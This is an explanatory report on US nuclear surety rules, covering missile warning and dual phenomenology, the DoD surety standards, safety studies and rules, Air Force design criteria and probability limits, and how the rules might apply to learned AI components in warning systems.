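# US nuclear surety rules, software certification and missile warning

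## Nuclear surety and the path from warning to weapon

Nuclear surety is the set of US rules, designs and procedures meant to prevent nuclear weapons from detonating by accident or being used without authority. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) describes surety as the safety, security and use control of nuclear weapons. The department shares this work with the Department of Defense. The Department of Energy designs and builds the warheads, while the Department of Defense holds them for most of their lives and supplies the missiles, aircraft and crews.

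The military definition is longer. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), an instruction to the whole department, surety covers the policies, procedures, controls and actions which ensure that no weapon suffers an incident, an unauthorized detonation or a loss of effectiveness between storage and target. Surety therefore requires more than safety, since a bomb that could never explode would not meet the definition. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the department's official nuclear handbook, says that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorizes it, and never otherwise. In the instruction, "prevent" means only to minimise the possibility of an event, which is weaker than its ordinary meaning.

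Surety rules apply to a *nuclear weapon system*, which consists of a nuclear weapon, a means of delivering it, and the associated support equipment, facilities, procedures, personnel and special transport vehicles. A Minuteman missile, its warhead, its silo, its crew and the van that brings the warhead to the silo belong to one system. It is debatable whether a satellite that detects other countries' missiles belongs to any such system.

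*Nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3) covers the sensors, command posts, links, procedures and people through which a President learns of an attack, decides what to do and directs the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Together they form a path from a foreign launch to an American one, with *warning* before the President's decision and *weapon control* after it.

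### Warning: from the launch to the President

An intercontinental missile can reach the continental United States in less than thirty minutes. The first sign of a launch is the heat of the rocket exhaust, which satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) detect within minutes of liftoff. The satellites send their data to ground stations, chiefly the Mission Control Station at Buckley in Colorado. Software there combines the data into event reports.

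For what follows, a good public guide is an instruction that US Strategic Command, the command responsible for the nuclear forces, issued in 2011 and later released with redactions. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, goes through it point by point, and cautions that a newer version may have replaced it. Strategic Command divides warning into three jobs:

- *Detection* is picking out a real event, such as a launch, from noise such as aurora, solar glare and interference.
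- *Discrimination* is working out, from the location and heading of the missile, whether it threatens US interests.
- *Notification* is passing the result to command centers by data link and by voice.

Lowering a detector's threshold makes it miss fewer missiles but produce more false reports. Strategic Command treats this balance as adjustable but accepts that no setting eliminates anomalous reports.

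Commanders accept more false reports in exchange for faster warning of short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, a policy they call "assured" warning. For an attack on North America, they want information that is "unambiguous", a word that recurs throughout the instruction. The same satellites and ground station serve both purposes. Hayes argues that information in a real crisis is normally degraded, and that a system designed on the assumption that it will be unambiguous is likely to mislead the people who rely on it.

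Iran's missile attack on bases in Iraq in January 2020 is an example of missile warning used without any step of weapon control. Air Force Times' *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021) identifies SBIRS as the source of the alert that let US and coalition troops reach their bunkers. The barrage damaged runways, tents, equipment and a helicopter, and 110 people later needed treatment for traumatic brain injuries, but nobody died. A false alert would have meant only that troops spent some time in a bunker unnecessarily.

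*Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment* (ITW/AA) is the system of sensors, processing and displays that detects a missile attack on North America and describes it to leaders. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, another chapter of the handbook, divides the system's work into four steps. Surveillance gathers and reports events from sensors around the world. Correlation combines those reports with one another and with intelligence. In the warning step, operators read automated displays and confirm them in voice conferences with the sensor sites. Assessment is a judgment of how likely it is that an attack is under way.

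For North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, weighs the sensor data and decides whether they are valid. If the responsible command cannot assess a missile attack, Strategic Command does so. The President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff then receive the assessment in an emergency conference.

### Dual phenomenology

The people in this chain look for confirmation from a second kind of sensor before they tell a President that missiles are coming. This practice, called *dual phenomenology*, uses two independent sources of information about the same event, each based on a different physical principle, usually infrared and radar. An infrared satellite detects the heat of a burning rocket motor. Later in the flight, a ground radar detects radio waves reflected off the missile itself. The main warning radars are in Alaska,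 California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain.

The two sensors use different physics because they are meant to fail for different reasons. Sunlight can register as a rocket plume on an infrared sensor, but it does not produce a missile track on radar. Suppose, for illustration, that each channel has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a nonexistent attack on a given night. If the errors are independent, the chance that both channels do so on the same night is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

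That multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. A fault in a shared component, such as the computer that merges the two channels' data or the display that shows the result, could make both channels falsely appear to indicate an attack at once. The second sensor therefore protects against sensing errors but does much less to protect against errors in later processing or display.

Confirmation also takes time, because the radar cannot track a missile until it has climbed into view, and a second sensor is not always available. Strategic Command grades the infrared and radar systems by the share of the threat area each covers: green for 75 percent or more, yellow for at least 25 but less than 75 percent, and red for less than 25 percent. A system rated green can leave up to a quarter of the area uncovered. Strategic Command's instruction also defines "stereo" coverage as two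 infrared sensors viewing one area from different angles. Stereo coverage helps to locate and characterise a missile, but it is not dual phenomenology, because whatever causes an error in one infrared sensor may cause the same error in the other.

### Weapon control: from the order to the weapon

Only the President can order the use of US nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the written policy to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper reserving the decision to the President. The President may consult military advisers, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), they must transmit and carry out the order once he has decided. A warning report informs his decision, but even after an alarming report, weapon control begins only when a person gives the order.

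The order travels as an emergency action message to missile crews, bombers and submarines. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, list the centers that support this traffic: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, Strategic Command's operations center in Nebraska, and two types of aircraft, the E-4B and the E-6B, in case an enemy destroys the fixed sites. They write that at least one E-4B is in the air at all times, but according to the official handbook, an aircraft is kept ready to take off within minutes. The E-6B can relay presidential orders and launch Minuteman missiles itself if the underground control centers cannot.

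The recipient must authenticate the message, which means confirming that it came from someone entitled to send it. Much of the detail is secret. One classified instruction sets minimum standards for communications security in nuclear command and control, and a separate restricted instruction covers the protection of nuclear coding equipment.

The Department of Defense's surety instruction distinguishes four actions the crew can then take, and its safety rules rely heavily on the distinctions. *Pre-arming* configures a weapon so that arming, launching or releasing it will start the sequence that leads to detonation. *Arming* readies it so that a fuzing signal will operate the firing system. *Launching* sends a missile into flight, and *releasing* separates a bomb or missile from an aircraft. The two-person rule also requires at least two certified people who know the task to be present whenever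 anyone has authorized access to a weapon, and each must be able to detect a wrong act.

The last stage in the path is the weapon itself. Inside a modern warhead, a barrier isolates the parts needed for detonation from outside electrical energy, and switches called stronglinks control whether that energy can pass through the barrier. One stronglink opens only on a particular pattern of long and short pulses that signals human intent. The weapon cannot store that pattern, so a person must enter it. A second stronglink opens on a pattern tied to the expected flight path. The weapon also needs components called weaklinks to detonate, and these fail early in a fire or crash, leaving it inert.

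Weapon designers must meet numerical limits on the chance of a premature nuclear detonation. In normal conditions, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident, before the enabling signals arrive, the limit is one in a million. These limits apply when nobody has ordered the weapon's use, so they do not protect against a genuine order that a President gives because of a false warning.

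### The ladder of rules

The surety rules start with the President and extend down to the armed services, with each level implementing the rules of the level above it. An "S-" in a document's number means the document is classified.

| Level | Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential directive | Presidential Policy Directive 35, on nuclear command and control, safety and security | December 2015 | Classified |
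| DoD directive | S-5210.81, on the same subjects | April 2017 | Classified |
| DoD instruction | 3150.02, on the surety program | December 2024 | Public |
| DoD manual | 3150.02, on weapon system safety | January 2014, changed May 2021 | Public |
| Service directive | Air Force Policy Directive 91-1 | January 2026 | Public |
| Service manuals | Air Force criteria for design and software | Various | Public |

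The instruction contains the four surety standards, which require the department to prevent, among other things, accidental or unauthorized arming and launch. The Department of Defense's manual, *DoDM 3150.02* (2014), sets out how officials study a weapon system and approve its safety rules. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) applies both documents to the service that operates the land-based missiles and bombers. Other classified documents outside this hierarchy include an instruction on controlling the use of nuclear weapons and a manual on their physical security.

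Outsiders can therefore read most of the working rules but not the presidential text they derive from. This gap matters most for command and control. The public instruction contains only one sentence of principle on the surety of that function and a reference to the classified directive S-5210.81, so any requirements that directive sets for warning systems are not public.

The levels are also updated at different times. The instruction was issued in 2024, a decade after the manual below it. Under the instruction, changes to the surety standards take effect only after new implementing documents are published. In July 2026 the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still included the 2014 manual with its 2021 change.

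An executive order of September 5, 2025 gave the Department of Defense a secondary title, the Department of War, and official texts since then may use either. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of War* (2026) has the new name in its title, while the 2024 surety instruction uses the old one throughout.

Missile warning has its own chain of documents. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction implements a different presidential directive, number 28 in an earlier series, along with instructions from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Surety and missile warning also use the word *certification* differently. In surety, it is a military department's determination that equipment, software, people, procedures, facilities and organizations can safely perform nuclear functions. Strategic Command certifies satellite data for use in the warning system, which does not mean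 that the sensor has passed a nuclear surety review.

### Learned components

These rules were written for hardware that engineers design and software that programmers write. A *learned component* is software whose behaviour comes mainly from parameters fitted to data; the usual example is a neural network. In a conventional launch detector, a programmer might write the rule that a bright point must persist for a certain number of frames and move in a certain way. To build a learned detector, engineers run a training procedure that adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until the outputs match a set of labelled examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule.

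Detection is an obvious place for such a component, because separating a plume from solar glare is a pattern-recognition problem. Hayes supposes artificial intelligence already supplements the warning system, though he names no specific application. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said the command would use artificial intelligence to speed up human decisions while keeping a human "in the loop".

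US policy is general, and its wording differs from text to text. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions, and "informing" plainly includes warning. Congress addressed artificial intelligence in section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether through the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of messages from command authorities or the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a decision. All three examples concern weapon control. Neither text includes a pass-or-fail test that an engineer could apply to a neural network.

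The surety rules do contain tests, so their scope matters. Do they apply to the sensors and software that detect and assess a missile attack, or only to the weapon and what controls it? If a contractor submitted a learned component for review under these rules, what would the reviewers have to do?

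## The DoD surety standards and weapon system safety rules

The public surety rules all derive from four short standards, which the Department of Defense set out most recently in its instruction of December 17, 2024. Officials judge every nuclear weapon system against them, from early design until retirement. The department must prevent:

1. a nuclear yield from a weapon in an accident or incident, or from one that an aircraft crew has jettisoned;
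2. deliberate pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing, unless emergency war orders or a competent authority call for it;
3. inadvertent pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones;
4. unauthorized access or actions, physical or digital, that may lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorized pre-arming, arming, launch or release.

Each weapon has a *stockpile-to-target sequence*, a document that lays out the steps between storage and target and the normal and abnormal conditions the weapon may meet on the way. The weapon must remain fully reliable in normal conditions. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash, it may stop working but must not go off.

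All four standards describe things that must not happen. None requires a weapon to work, although surety includes keeping weapons effective. The standards also do not address the reasons for an order, so a valid order satisfies the standard on deliberate use whatever the person who gave it believed.

### The change to the fourth standard

The fourth standard used to be much vaguer. *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), the directive that the 2024 instruction replaced, has the same first three standards, but its fourth requires only "adequate security" for nuclear weapons. The reader has to consult a separate directive on protecting the weapons to learn what "adequate" means. The 2024 instruction specifies the acts to prevent, the routes an intruder might take and the outcomes that matter.

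The spread of digital technology prompted the change. Acting deputy under secretary Deborah Rosenblum said in *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, a press release issued with the instruction, that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The Department of Defense was replacing Cold War equipment with systems that depend more on computers and expected these to bring new vulnerabilities.

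The Department of Defense defines "digital means" broadly, as any method of logical access to information technology, operational technology and their interfaces. This includes hardware, firmware and software that generate, process, protect, store or communicate data. But the glossary still defines "unauthorized access" as close *physical* proximity to a weapon. On a literal reading, that excludes remote hacking, which the standard covers only through the words "unauthorized actions". This may make little difference if an intruder alters something, but it is less clear whether "unauthorized actions" covers an intruder who only reads data on a network.

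The new standard is narrower than the old one in one respect. "Adequate security" could easily include protection against a saboteur who merely ruins a weapon. The new wording covers only acts that may lead to a weapon's loss or to its unauthorized pre-arming, arming, launch or release. The instruction's definition of security still includes sabotage, but no standard clearly covers it any longer.

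On the public evidence, the new standard is not yet in force. Paragraph 1.3 of the instruction, which delays changes to the standards, requires the services to revise their own documents as well. The 2014 safety manual, still current in July 2026, contains the old fourth standard. The classified nuclear weapon security manual dates from May 2022, according to the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*.

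The Department of the Air Force revised its policy directive in January 2026, but the directive does not restate the standards, and its summary of changes mentions only current references and publication guidelines. A group that studied a weapon system under the manual in mid-2026 would therefore still have judged it against "adequate security", unless a non-public document had already made the change.

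Paragraph 1.3 delays only the standards. The instruction's other duties have applied since December 2024. The military departments must report cyber, supply-chain and emerging-technology risks to the assistant secretary responsible for nuclear programs. The National Security Agency must look for vulnerabilities in the software, firmware and hardware of nuclear weapon systems. Officials must therefore collect evidence about digital threats before the standard covering those threats takes effect.

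### Prevention, positive measures and certification

Since "prevent" means only to minimise the possibility of an event, how strict the requirement is depends on how small that possibility must be. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) sets numerical limits for the weapon itself. If the high explosive detonates at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The design must achieve this property, called *one-point safety*, without relying on a separate safing device.

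The limits on premature detonation loosen as a weapon comes closer to use. A warhead's limit rises from one in a billion in normal conditions before launch to one in ten thousand between launch and the final arming signal. For a bomb that has received its pre-arm signal, the chance of a premature detonation that endangers the aircraft must not exceed one in a thousand. The manual contains no numerical limit for deliberate misuse or accidental launch, so reviewers have to decide what counts as minimal.

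*Positive measures* are the design features, safeguards, and procedural and administrative actions used to meet the standards. Their express purpose is to keep weapons safe, secure and under control. Examples include a stronglink in a warhead and the two-person rule. The Department of Defense applies positive measures in layers to reduce single points of failure, and expects them to provide "acceptable assurance" rather than certainty. Its older definition referred to "physical safeguards", while the 2024 instruction refers only to "safeguards", which could include protections in software. Because procedures count as positive measures, officials can compensate for a design weakness by restricting what crews do.

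Certification brings the standards down to individual items. For a piece of support equipment or software, the process runs as follows:

- The program manager, who is responsible for developing the system, has it designed, analysed and tested, and submits the data.
- Independent reviewers compare the data with the military department's own safety criteria and recommend a decision. The Air Force has separate criteria for system design and for software.
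- The military department certifies the item and records the decision in a publication, or sends the package back for more work.

Reviewers check three requirements: the equipment must not expose a weapon to abnormal conditions, send it an unintended signal, or help anyone send it an unauthorized one. Any later modification that could degrade surety requires a new certification. For the warhead itself, the Department of Energy certifies safety, and the Department of Defense accepts that judgment after a joint design review. Even a fully certified system cannot enter service until it has undergone a safety study and has approved safety rules.

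### The safety study

The *Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group* carries out the study. The military department that owns the system convenes the group for that study alone and disbands it after accepting its report. Members come from the military departments, Strategic Command, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Department of Energy. The Department of Energy must supply a voting member under its 2026 order on joint surety work.

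The chair is normally a colonel, a Navy captain or a civilian of equal grade, and the members are at most one grade lower. No member may be directly responsible for designing, developing or producing the system under study. Members can invite technical advisers, who join the discussion but have no vote.

The Department of Defense provides for six kinds of study over a system's life:

| Study | When it happens | What it is for |
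|---|---|---|
| Initial | After the design and cost study, before full-scale engineering | Finding safety concerns while the design is still easy to change |
| Preliminary | During development, if the military department wants it | Finding deficiencies in the design, hardware and procedures |
| Interim | Later in development, if the design or planned operations have changed significantly | Checking that the system can still meet the standards |
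| Pre-operational | Early enough for rules to be in place 60 days before service | Judging the system against the standards and drafting its rules |
| Operational safety review | In the second year after the first rules, then at least every five years | Judging the system as crews actually operate it |
| Special | After an accident, a modification or the discovery of an unsafe condition, or on request | Investigating a particular problem |

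The Department of Defense's *Types of Studies and Reviews* (1996), an appendix to the previous manual, included a seventh type of study, for transport. It required one at least every three years for movements that no other study covered. The current manual has no separate transport study, although safety rules still apply to transport.

At least thirty days before a study begins, members receive a technical description of the system, an account of its safety features, and the current or draft rules. They then hear briefings, read accident and inspection records, and watch crews at work, with training or inert weapons where possible. They also review how the unit that would deliver the weapon authenticates a nuclear control order. The manual's list of study tasks does not include a review of how anyone decided to send that order.

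The group concludes that the system meets the standards, that it does not meet them, or that nobody can verify that it does. Neither of the last two conclusions automatically takes a weapon out of service. If a system does not meet the standards, the group can draft rules that would bring it up to them, or rules that let operations continue with a known vulnerability while keeping the system as safe as its mission allows. The group must describe the sequence of events that could cause harm and justify any limits it proposes. If the group finds a hazard, the chair can recommend an immediate halt.

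A weapon can stay in service after failing a standard, provided that officials have recorded the failure and accepted a way to manage it. There is also an established category for systems whose safety nobody can demonstrate. A learned component that reviewers could not fully analyse might put a weapon system in that category, and the group could then restrict the system's use rather than ban it.

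All members who took part sign the report, and after that only administrative errors can be changed. Members who disagree can attach a minority opinion in the same format as the main findings. The military department then approves or rejects each recommendation, giving its reasons.

### From draft to approved rules

If the group has drafted new rules, the military department prepares a *safety rules package*. After an executive summary, Part A describes the system and how crews will operate it, Part B lists its safety features, and Part C contains the rules. The Department of Defense sets a sixty-day timetable, counted from the day the group finishes:

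| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 | The military department sends the report and proposed rules to the assistant secretary for nuclear programs |
| 28 | The assistant secretary coordinates them with the Joint Staff, the Department of Energy and other offices |
| 42 | The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment approves them |
| 46 | The assistant secretary returns them to the military department and the Joint Staff |
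| 60 | The military department distributes the updated rules |

The reviewers have different powers. Officials must resolve any critical objection from the Joint Staff or the Defense Threat Reduction Agency before they ask the under secretary for approval, but they need only consider an objection from the Department of Energy, whose laboratories designed the warhead. However, a senior Department of Energy official must formally concur or refuse to concur with the proposed rules. Either the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense can take an unresolved dispute to their joint Nuclear Weapons Council or to its safety committee.

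Approval holds only if Parts A and B stay substantially the same as the description the group studied. Otherwise, a program office could obtain rules for one design and field another. In urgent cases, the under secretary can grant interim approval for up to six months. Units can then train and can take custody of, store, maintain and move weapons, but they cannot use the weapons in exercises. They can carry out nuclear operations only in response to a valid release order.

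### What a published set contains

The U.S. Air Force publishes its safety rules as short instructions. *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), which covers Minuteman III, and *Safety Rules for U.S. Strategic Bomber Aircraft* (2024) are fifteen pages each. *Safety Rules for the Airborne Launch Control System* (2022) is ten pages and covers the equipment that lets an aircraft crew launch Minuteman missiles, so equipment that controls a launch can have its own safety rules even when it is far from the missile. Each of the three instructions replaced one less than five years old.

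An older edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for US Strategic Bombers* (1997) assigns responsibilities in one part and gives the rules for each weapon system in the other. Officials could change or supplement those rules only through the service's procedures for safety studies. An older edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) lists the exact combinations of missile, reentry vehicle and warhead it covers, such as the Peacekeeper missile with the Mark 21 reentry vehicle and the W87 warhead. Some Minuteman entries also name the launch-control equipment.

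A complete package of safety rules combines rules specific to one weapon system with general rules that apply to all. Under the Department of Defense's general rules, crews may not use a real weapon for training or troubleshooting unless a specific rule allows it. They may use one in exercises unless a specific rule forbids it. Everyone and everything taking part in operations must be certified, and commanders must keep the number of people to a minimum. Before an operational test, inspectors must confirm that the test assembly does not contain a nuclear warhead.

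Under the U.S. Air Force's instruction on the two-person concept, a team may depart from the concept if the weapon system's safety rules expressly authorize it or if an emergency immediately threatens people or the weapon. A war plan exercise does not count as such an emergency.

In an emergency, crews may depart from the safety rules, with two exceptions. They may not hand a weapon to allied forces without a valid nuclear control order, and they may not expend one without a valid, authenticated order. Under the plans for the area, crews may jettison an unarmed weapon from an aircraft in distress. The military departments can impose stricter limits than the approved rules, but they cannot change the rules on their own. The rules only limit how crews carry out an operation, and permission for the operation must come from elsewhere.

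### Unauthorized and inadvertent launch analysis

The surety group uses evidence from two kinds of technical study about how a weapon might leave its launcher when it should not. An *unauthorized launch analysis* looks for ways people could deliberately launch or release a weapon before an emergency war order is executed. An *inadvertent launch analysis* looks for ways faults, natural events or mistakes could cause an unintended launch. Both cover the whole weapon system, including the launch platform, the control and launching equipment, and the support systems.

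The U.S. Air Force described the first kind in an older instruction on ground-launched missiles. Analysts looked for weak points that one or more people could exploit, openly or covertly, to get around the safety and security features and launch a missile under its own power, and they suggested remedies. Their report contributed to a technical nuclear safety analysis, which supported the safety study and helped officials write the rules. Because such a report amounts to a guide to defeating the safeguards, the Department of Defense restricts it to people with a strict need to know. The surety group uses the report to judge compliance with the standard on deliberate use.

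An inadvertent launch analysis usually relies on a *fault tree*. The analyst starts with the unwanted event and works backwards through the failures that could cause it, noting which must occur together and which are sufficient alone. Suppose a missile can ignite by accident only if a safety switch fails and a stray signal arrives, and that either of two circuits can produce the signal. If the switch has a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given year, and each circuit has a one in ten thousand chance of sending a stray signal, the chance of accidental ignition that year is about 0.001 × (0.0001 + 0.0001), or two in ten million. As with paired warning sensors, the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. The surety group uses the result to judge compliance with the standard on inadvertent use, although the department does not require the analysis to produce a number.

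Under the department's definitions, neither analysis would cover a launch ordered because of a false warning, since the crew would be intentionally carrying out a war order.

Analysts normally begin both analyses as soon as they have enough design data, and update them when the system changes. The surety group reviews them, where they apply, in its pre-operational, operational and special studies. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996), a chapter of the previous manual, describes both analyses in almost the same words as the current manual.

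The main difference is in the role of *probabilistic risk assessment*, which estimates how often accidents happen, how severe they are and whom they would affect. In 1996 the department listed it as a separate technique alongside the two launch analyses. The current manual replaces it in that list with the "special safety assessment", a limited study of one incident or issue, and treats probabilistic risk assessment mostly as a tool within other studies. The department has also softened an admission about conditions that occur together, such as a crash followed by a fire. In 1996 it wrote that such combinations "have not been tested extensively", but the current manual says they "may not have been".

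## Air Force safety design criteria for nuclear weapon systems

The four surety standards are too general for an engineer to design a bomb rack from, so the Air Force sets detailed minimum safety criteria in DAFMAN 91-118, a 43-page manual that it issued in March 2020 and changed in February 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Department of the Air Force Guidance Memorandum to DAFMAN 91-118* (2023) amended several paragraphs in September 2023 and was due to lapse after a year unless the service wrote the amendments into the manual. The 2020 manual appears to be the latest public edition, but the reference list in the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), an instruction last revised in March 2026, still lists the 2015 edition.

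The criteria cover combat aircraft, ground-launched and air-launched missiles, bombs, arming and fuzing systems, and test equipment. They also cover the buildings where crews store and maintain weapons, and the trailers, hoists and trucks that move them. Missile silos and launch control centers count as part of the missile system rather than as buildings. A separate manual covers software. Ordinary screwdrivers, practice bombs and unmodified commercial trucks need no separate certification.

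Most of the criteria protect the six *critical functions* that ready a nuclear weapon for use: authorization, pre-arming, arming, launching, releasing and navigation validation. *Authorization* unlocks the weapon system, for example through a permissive action link, a coded lock on many nuclear bombs. *Navigation validation* checks that a guided weapon is heading for an authorized target. A guided missile that fails this check must not produce a nuclear yield.

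An operational system does not have to change each time the criteria become stricter. If the Air Force modifies the system, however, the design must meet the current criteria or the program office must obtain a formal deviation.

### Failures the criteria block

The broadest criterion is that no single component may authorize, pre-arm, arm, launch or release a weapon by failing or operating accidentally. Before an authorized nuclear action begins, no two independent human errors or unauthorized acts may cause any of these events either. If one crew member sets a switch incorrectly and another misreads a checklist, for example, the weapon should still be safe.

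Under another criterion, the electronics that generate a coded pre-arm signal must not store the information needed to produce it until the moment of use, and must erase that information after sending the signal. A short circuit that triggers the generator at the wrong time therefore cannot produce the right signal. Similarly, a missile system may not contain enough information to launch until an emergency action message arrives.

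In missile systems, "arm" and "safe" must be two separate signals, and the absence of one must not count as the other. If a circuit treated the loss of one signal as the other, a cut cable could arm the missile or be mistaken for a command to make it safe.

Aircraft need a *reversible in-flight lock*, which holds the weapon in place even if the release mechanism applies its full force. Unlocking it takes two separate human actions, and the lock engages again if it loses power. It prevents a stray electrical pulse from dropping the weapon during a routine flight.

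The 2020 manual bars any one missile operator from transmitting the authorization "or" launch command. The 2023 memorandum replaced "or" with "and". Read literally, the criterion now stops one person from sending both commands, but not from sending just one of them.

### Energy control and information control

How the weapon recognises a command determines which components count as critical. The current manual describes two approaches. An earlier edition, the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design and Evaluation Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994), gives plainer definitions.

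Under the *Energy Control Concept*, a critical device operates when it receives a strong enough electrical signal. Safety depends on keeping that much energy away from the weapon until the crew removes the controls that block it. Under the *Information Control Concept*, the device responds only to a uniquely coded signal. Reviewers assume the worst case for electrical power, so safety depends on how unlikely anything else is to produce the code.

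Designers of energy-control systems must isolate critical circuits, physically and electrically, from all others. Otherwise, if a bomb's pre-arm device closes when it receives 28 volts, any nearby 28-volt wire with worn-through insulation could operate it, even a wire that feeds a cockpit lamp. The circuits that control and release the weapon may not share a connector with non-nuclear functions.

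Now suppose the device needs a sequence of 20 pulses, each long or short. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, so a random one has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching. Real faults are rarely random, because a stuck or oscillating circuit repeats itself, so designers have to choose a pattern that such faults would not produce. Safety then depends mainly on the parts that can generate, store or alter the code, and much less on the lamp's wiring.

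A component can carry a critical command without being critical itself. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a component has no safety impact on a signal that it can neither interpret nor harmfully alter. This applies, for example, to a converter that passes on an encrypted pre-arm message. But in an energy-control system, the same converter could be dangerous simply because power from its supply might reach the bomb.

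Many deployed systems use information control or a mixture of the two, and authorization features must use information control. Information control reduces the number of wires that reviewers have to consider, but makes the computers that handle the code much more important.

### Physical limits

Many of the manual's numbers are engineering limits that someone can check with a meter, a test load or a stress calculation. The "no-fire" current below is the highest current that will not set off an explosive device.

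| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and test current in energy-control systems | At most one-tenth of the no-fire level of the most sensitive component |
| Current that radio waves induce in a ballistic missile's electrically fired devices | 20 decibels below the no-fire current, which is also a factor of ten |
| Logic power that reaches the weapon by mistake in energy-control systems with shared signal lines | Below one-tenth of the level that activates a critical function |
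| Static electricity on systems that refuel in flight | A 300-kilovolt discharge must not activate critical signals or damage safety parts |
| Loose ends of cable shielding | No longer than 6 inches |
| Strength of transport and support equipment | The load that would permanently deform the material must be at least three times the working load (2023 memorandum) |
| Strength where movement raises the load above 1.5 times its rating | A safety factor of two |
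| Compressive stress in equipment | At most half the material's yield strength |
| Parking brakes | Must hold a full load for 15 minutes on an 11.5-degree slope, facing up and facing down |
| Lifts after a power or hydraulic failure | May sink no more than 0.5 inches per hour |
| Free-standing supports | Must stay stable when tipped by up to 11 degrees |
| Cargo restraints on the ground | 0.8 g forward, 0.5 g backward and sideways, 0.2 g upward |
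| Cargo restraints in the air | 3.0 g forward, 1.5 g backward and sideways, 3.7 g upward, 4.5 g downward |

### Probability limits for delivery systems

The U.S. Air Force moved its probability limits into the manual from a separate instruction. The limits below apply to faults and failures in missiles, aircraft and their equipment. Each probability must be lower than the figure shown, and "lifetime" means the system's lifetime.

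| Function | Unwanted event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | None specified | No number |
| Pre-arming | The system sends the pre-arm signal inadvertently | 10⁻⁶ per delivery vehicle over its lifetime, in normal conditions |
| Arming | The arming and fuzing system fails after pre-arming but before launch or release | 10⁻⁴ per pre-armed weapon, in normal conditions; for ballistic missiles, the period runs from launch to release of the reentry vehicles |
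| Launching | A rocket motor ignites accidentally | 10⁻⁷ per missile over its lifetime, in normal conditions |
| Launching | A ground-launched missile runs through its countdown and launches inadvertently | 10⁻¹² per missile over its lifetime, in normal conditions |
| Releasing | A weapon drops while the release system is locked | 10⁻⁶ per weapon station over its lifetime, in normal conditions |
| Releasing | A weapon drops while the release system is unlocked | 10⁻³ per unlocking, in normal conditions |
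| Navigation validation | The system wrongly signals that guidance is good | 10⁻³ per missile |
| None (extra precaution) | Power or a message other than the pre-arm command reaches the warhead or bomb inadvertently | 10⁻⁴ per delivery vehicle over its lifetime, in normal conditions |

The strictest limit, one in a trillion, applies to a missile that launches at a preset target and is 100,000 times stricter than the limit for accidental ignition. The Air Force gives no public reason for the difference. A likely reason is that a missile on its planned flight path would produce the conditions that must occur before some of the warhead's safety devices open.

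The criteria set no numerical limit for authorization, but it affects the other calculations. Reviewers of an aircraft must assume that someone has already activated the authorization device, so the rest of the design must meet the limits without it. Reviewers of a ground-launched missile may count the device as a safeguard if crews do not activate it until just before use.

These limits do not cover deliberate acts. The U.S. Air Force has numerical standards for protecting launch and authorization codes against unauthorized launch, but designers must ask the Air Force Safety Center for them. For fires and crashes, the Air Force requires protective features in the delivery vehicle without setting a probability.

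### Limits on accidental nuclear yield

The same manual has three limits on an unintended nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT:

- less than one in a billion per weapon over its stockpile lifetime, if the weapon has not received its unique pre-arming signal or sensed the environment or trajectory of real use;
- less than one in a million per weapon during exposure to abnormal environments, again without the unique signal or environment;
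- less than one in ten thousand per event without the arming signal, where an "event" is a pre-arm command followed by a deliberate launch or release.

The first two match the limits that the Department of Energy sets for warhead designers. The department's August 2026 order defines the first limit "per NW lifetime", where NW means nuclear weapon, and the second "per credible NW accident or exposure to abnormal environments". Both apply before the weapon receives its *enabling input stimuli*, the signals and environments that operate its safety devices. They are both design requirements and the department's negotiating positions when it agrees with the military on the characteristics of a new or refurbished warhead.

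The billion-to-one figure is for one weapon's whole life, so the risk for a stockpile depends on its size and age. Suppose, for example, that the United States keeps 4,000 warheads for 40 years each, and every warhead exactly meets the limit.

- Expected detonations over 40 years: 4,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 4 × 10⁻⁶
- Expected detonations per year: 4 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 40 = 10⁻⁷

That is an average of one every ten million years if the stockpile stays the same size. The sum is valid even if warhead failures are related, because expected numbers still add up.

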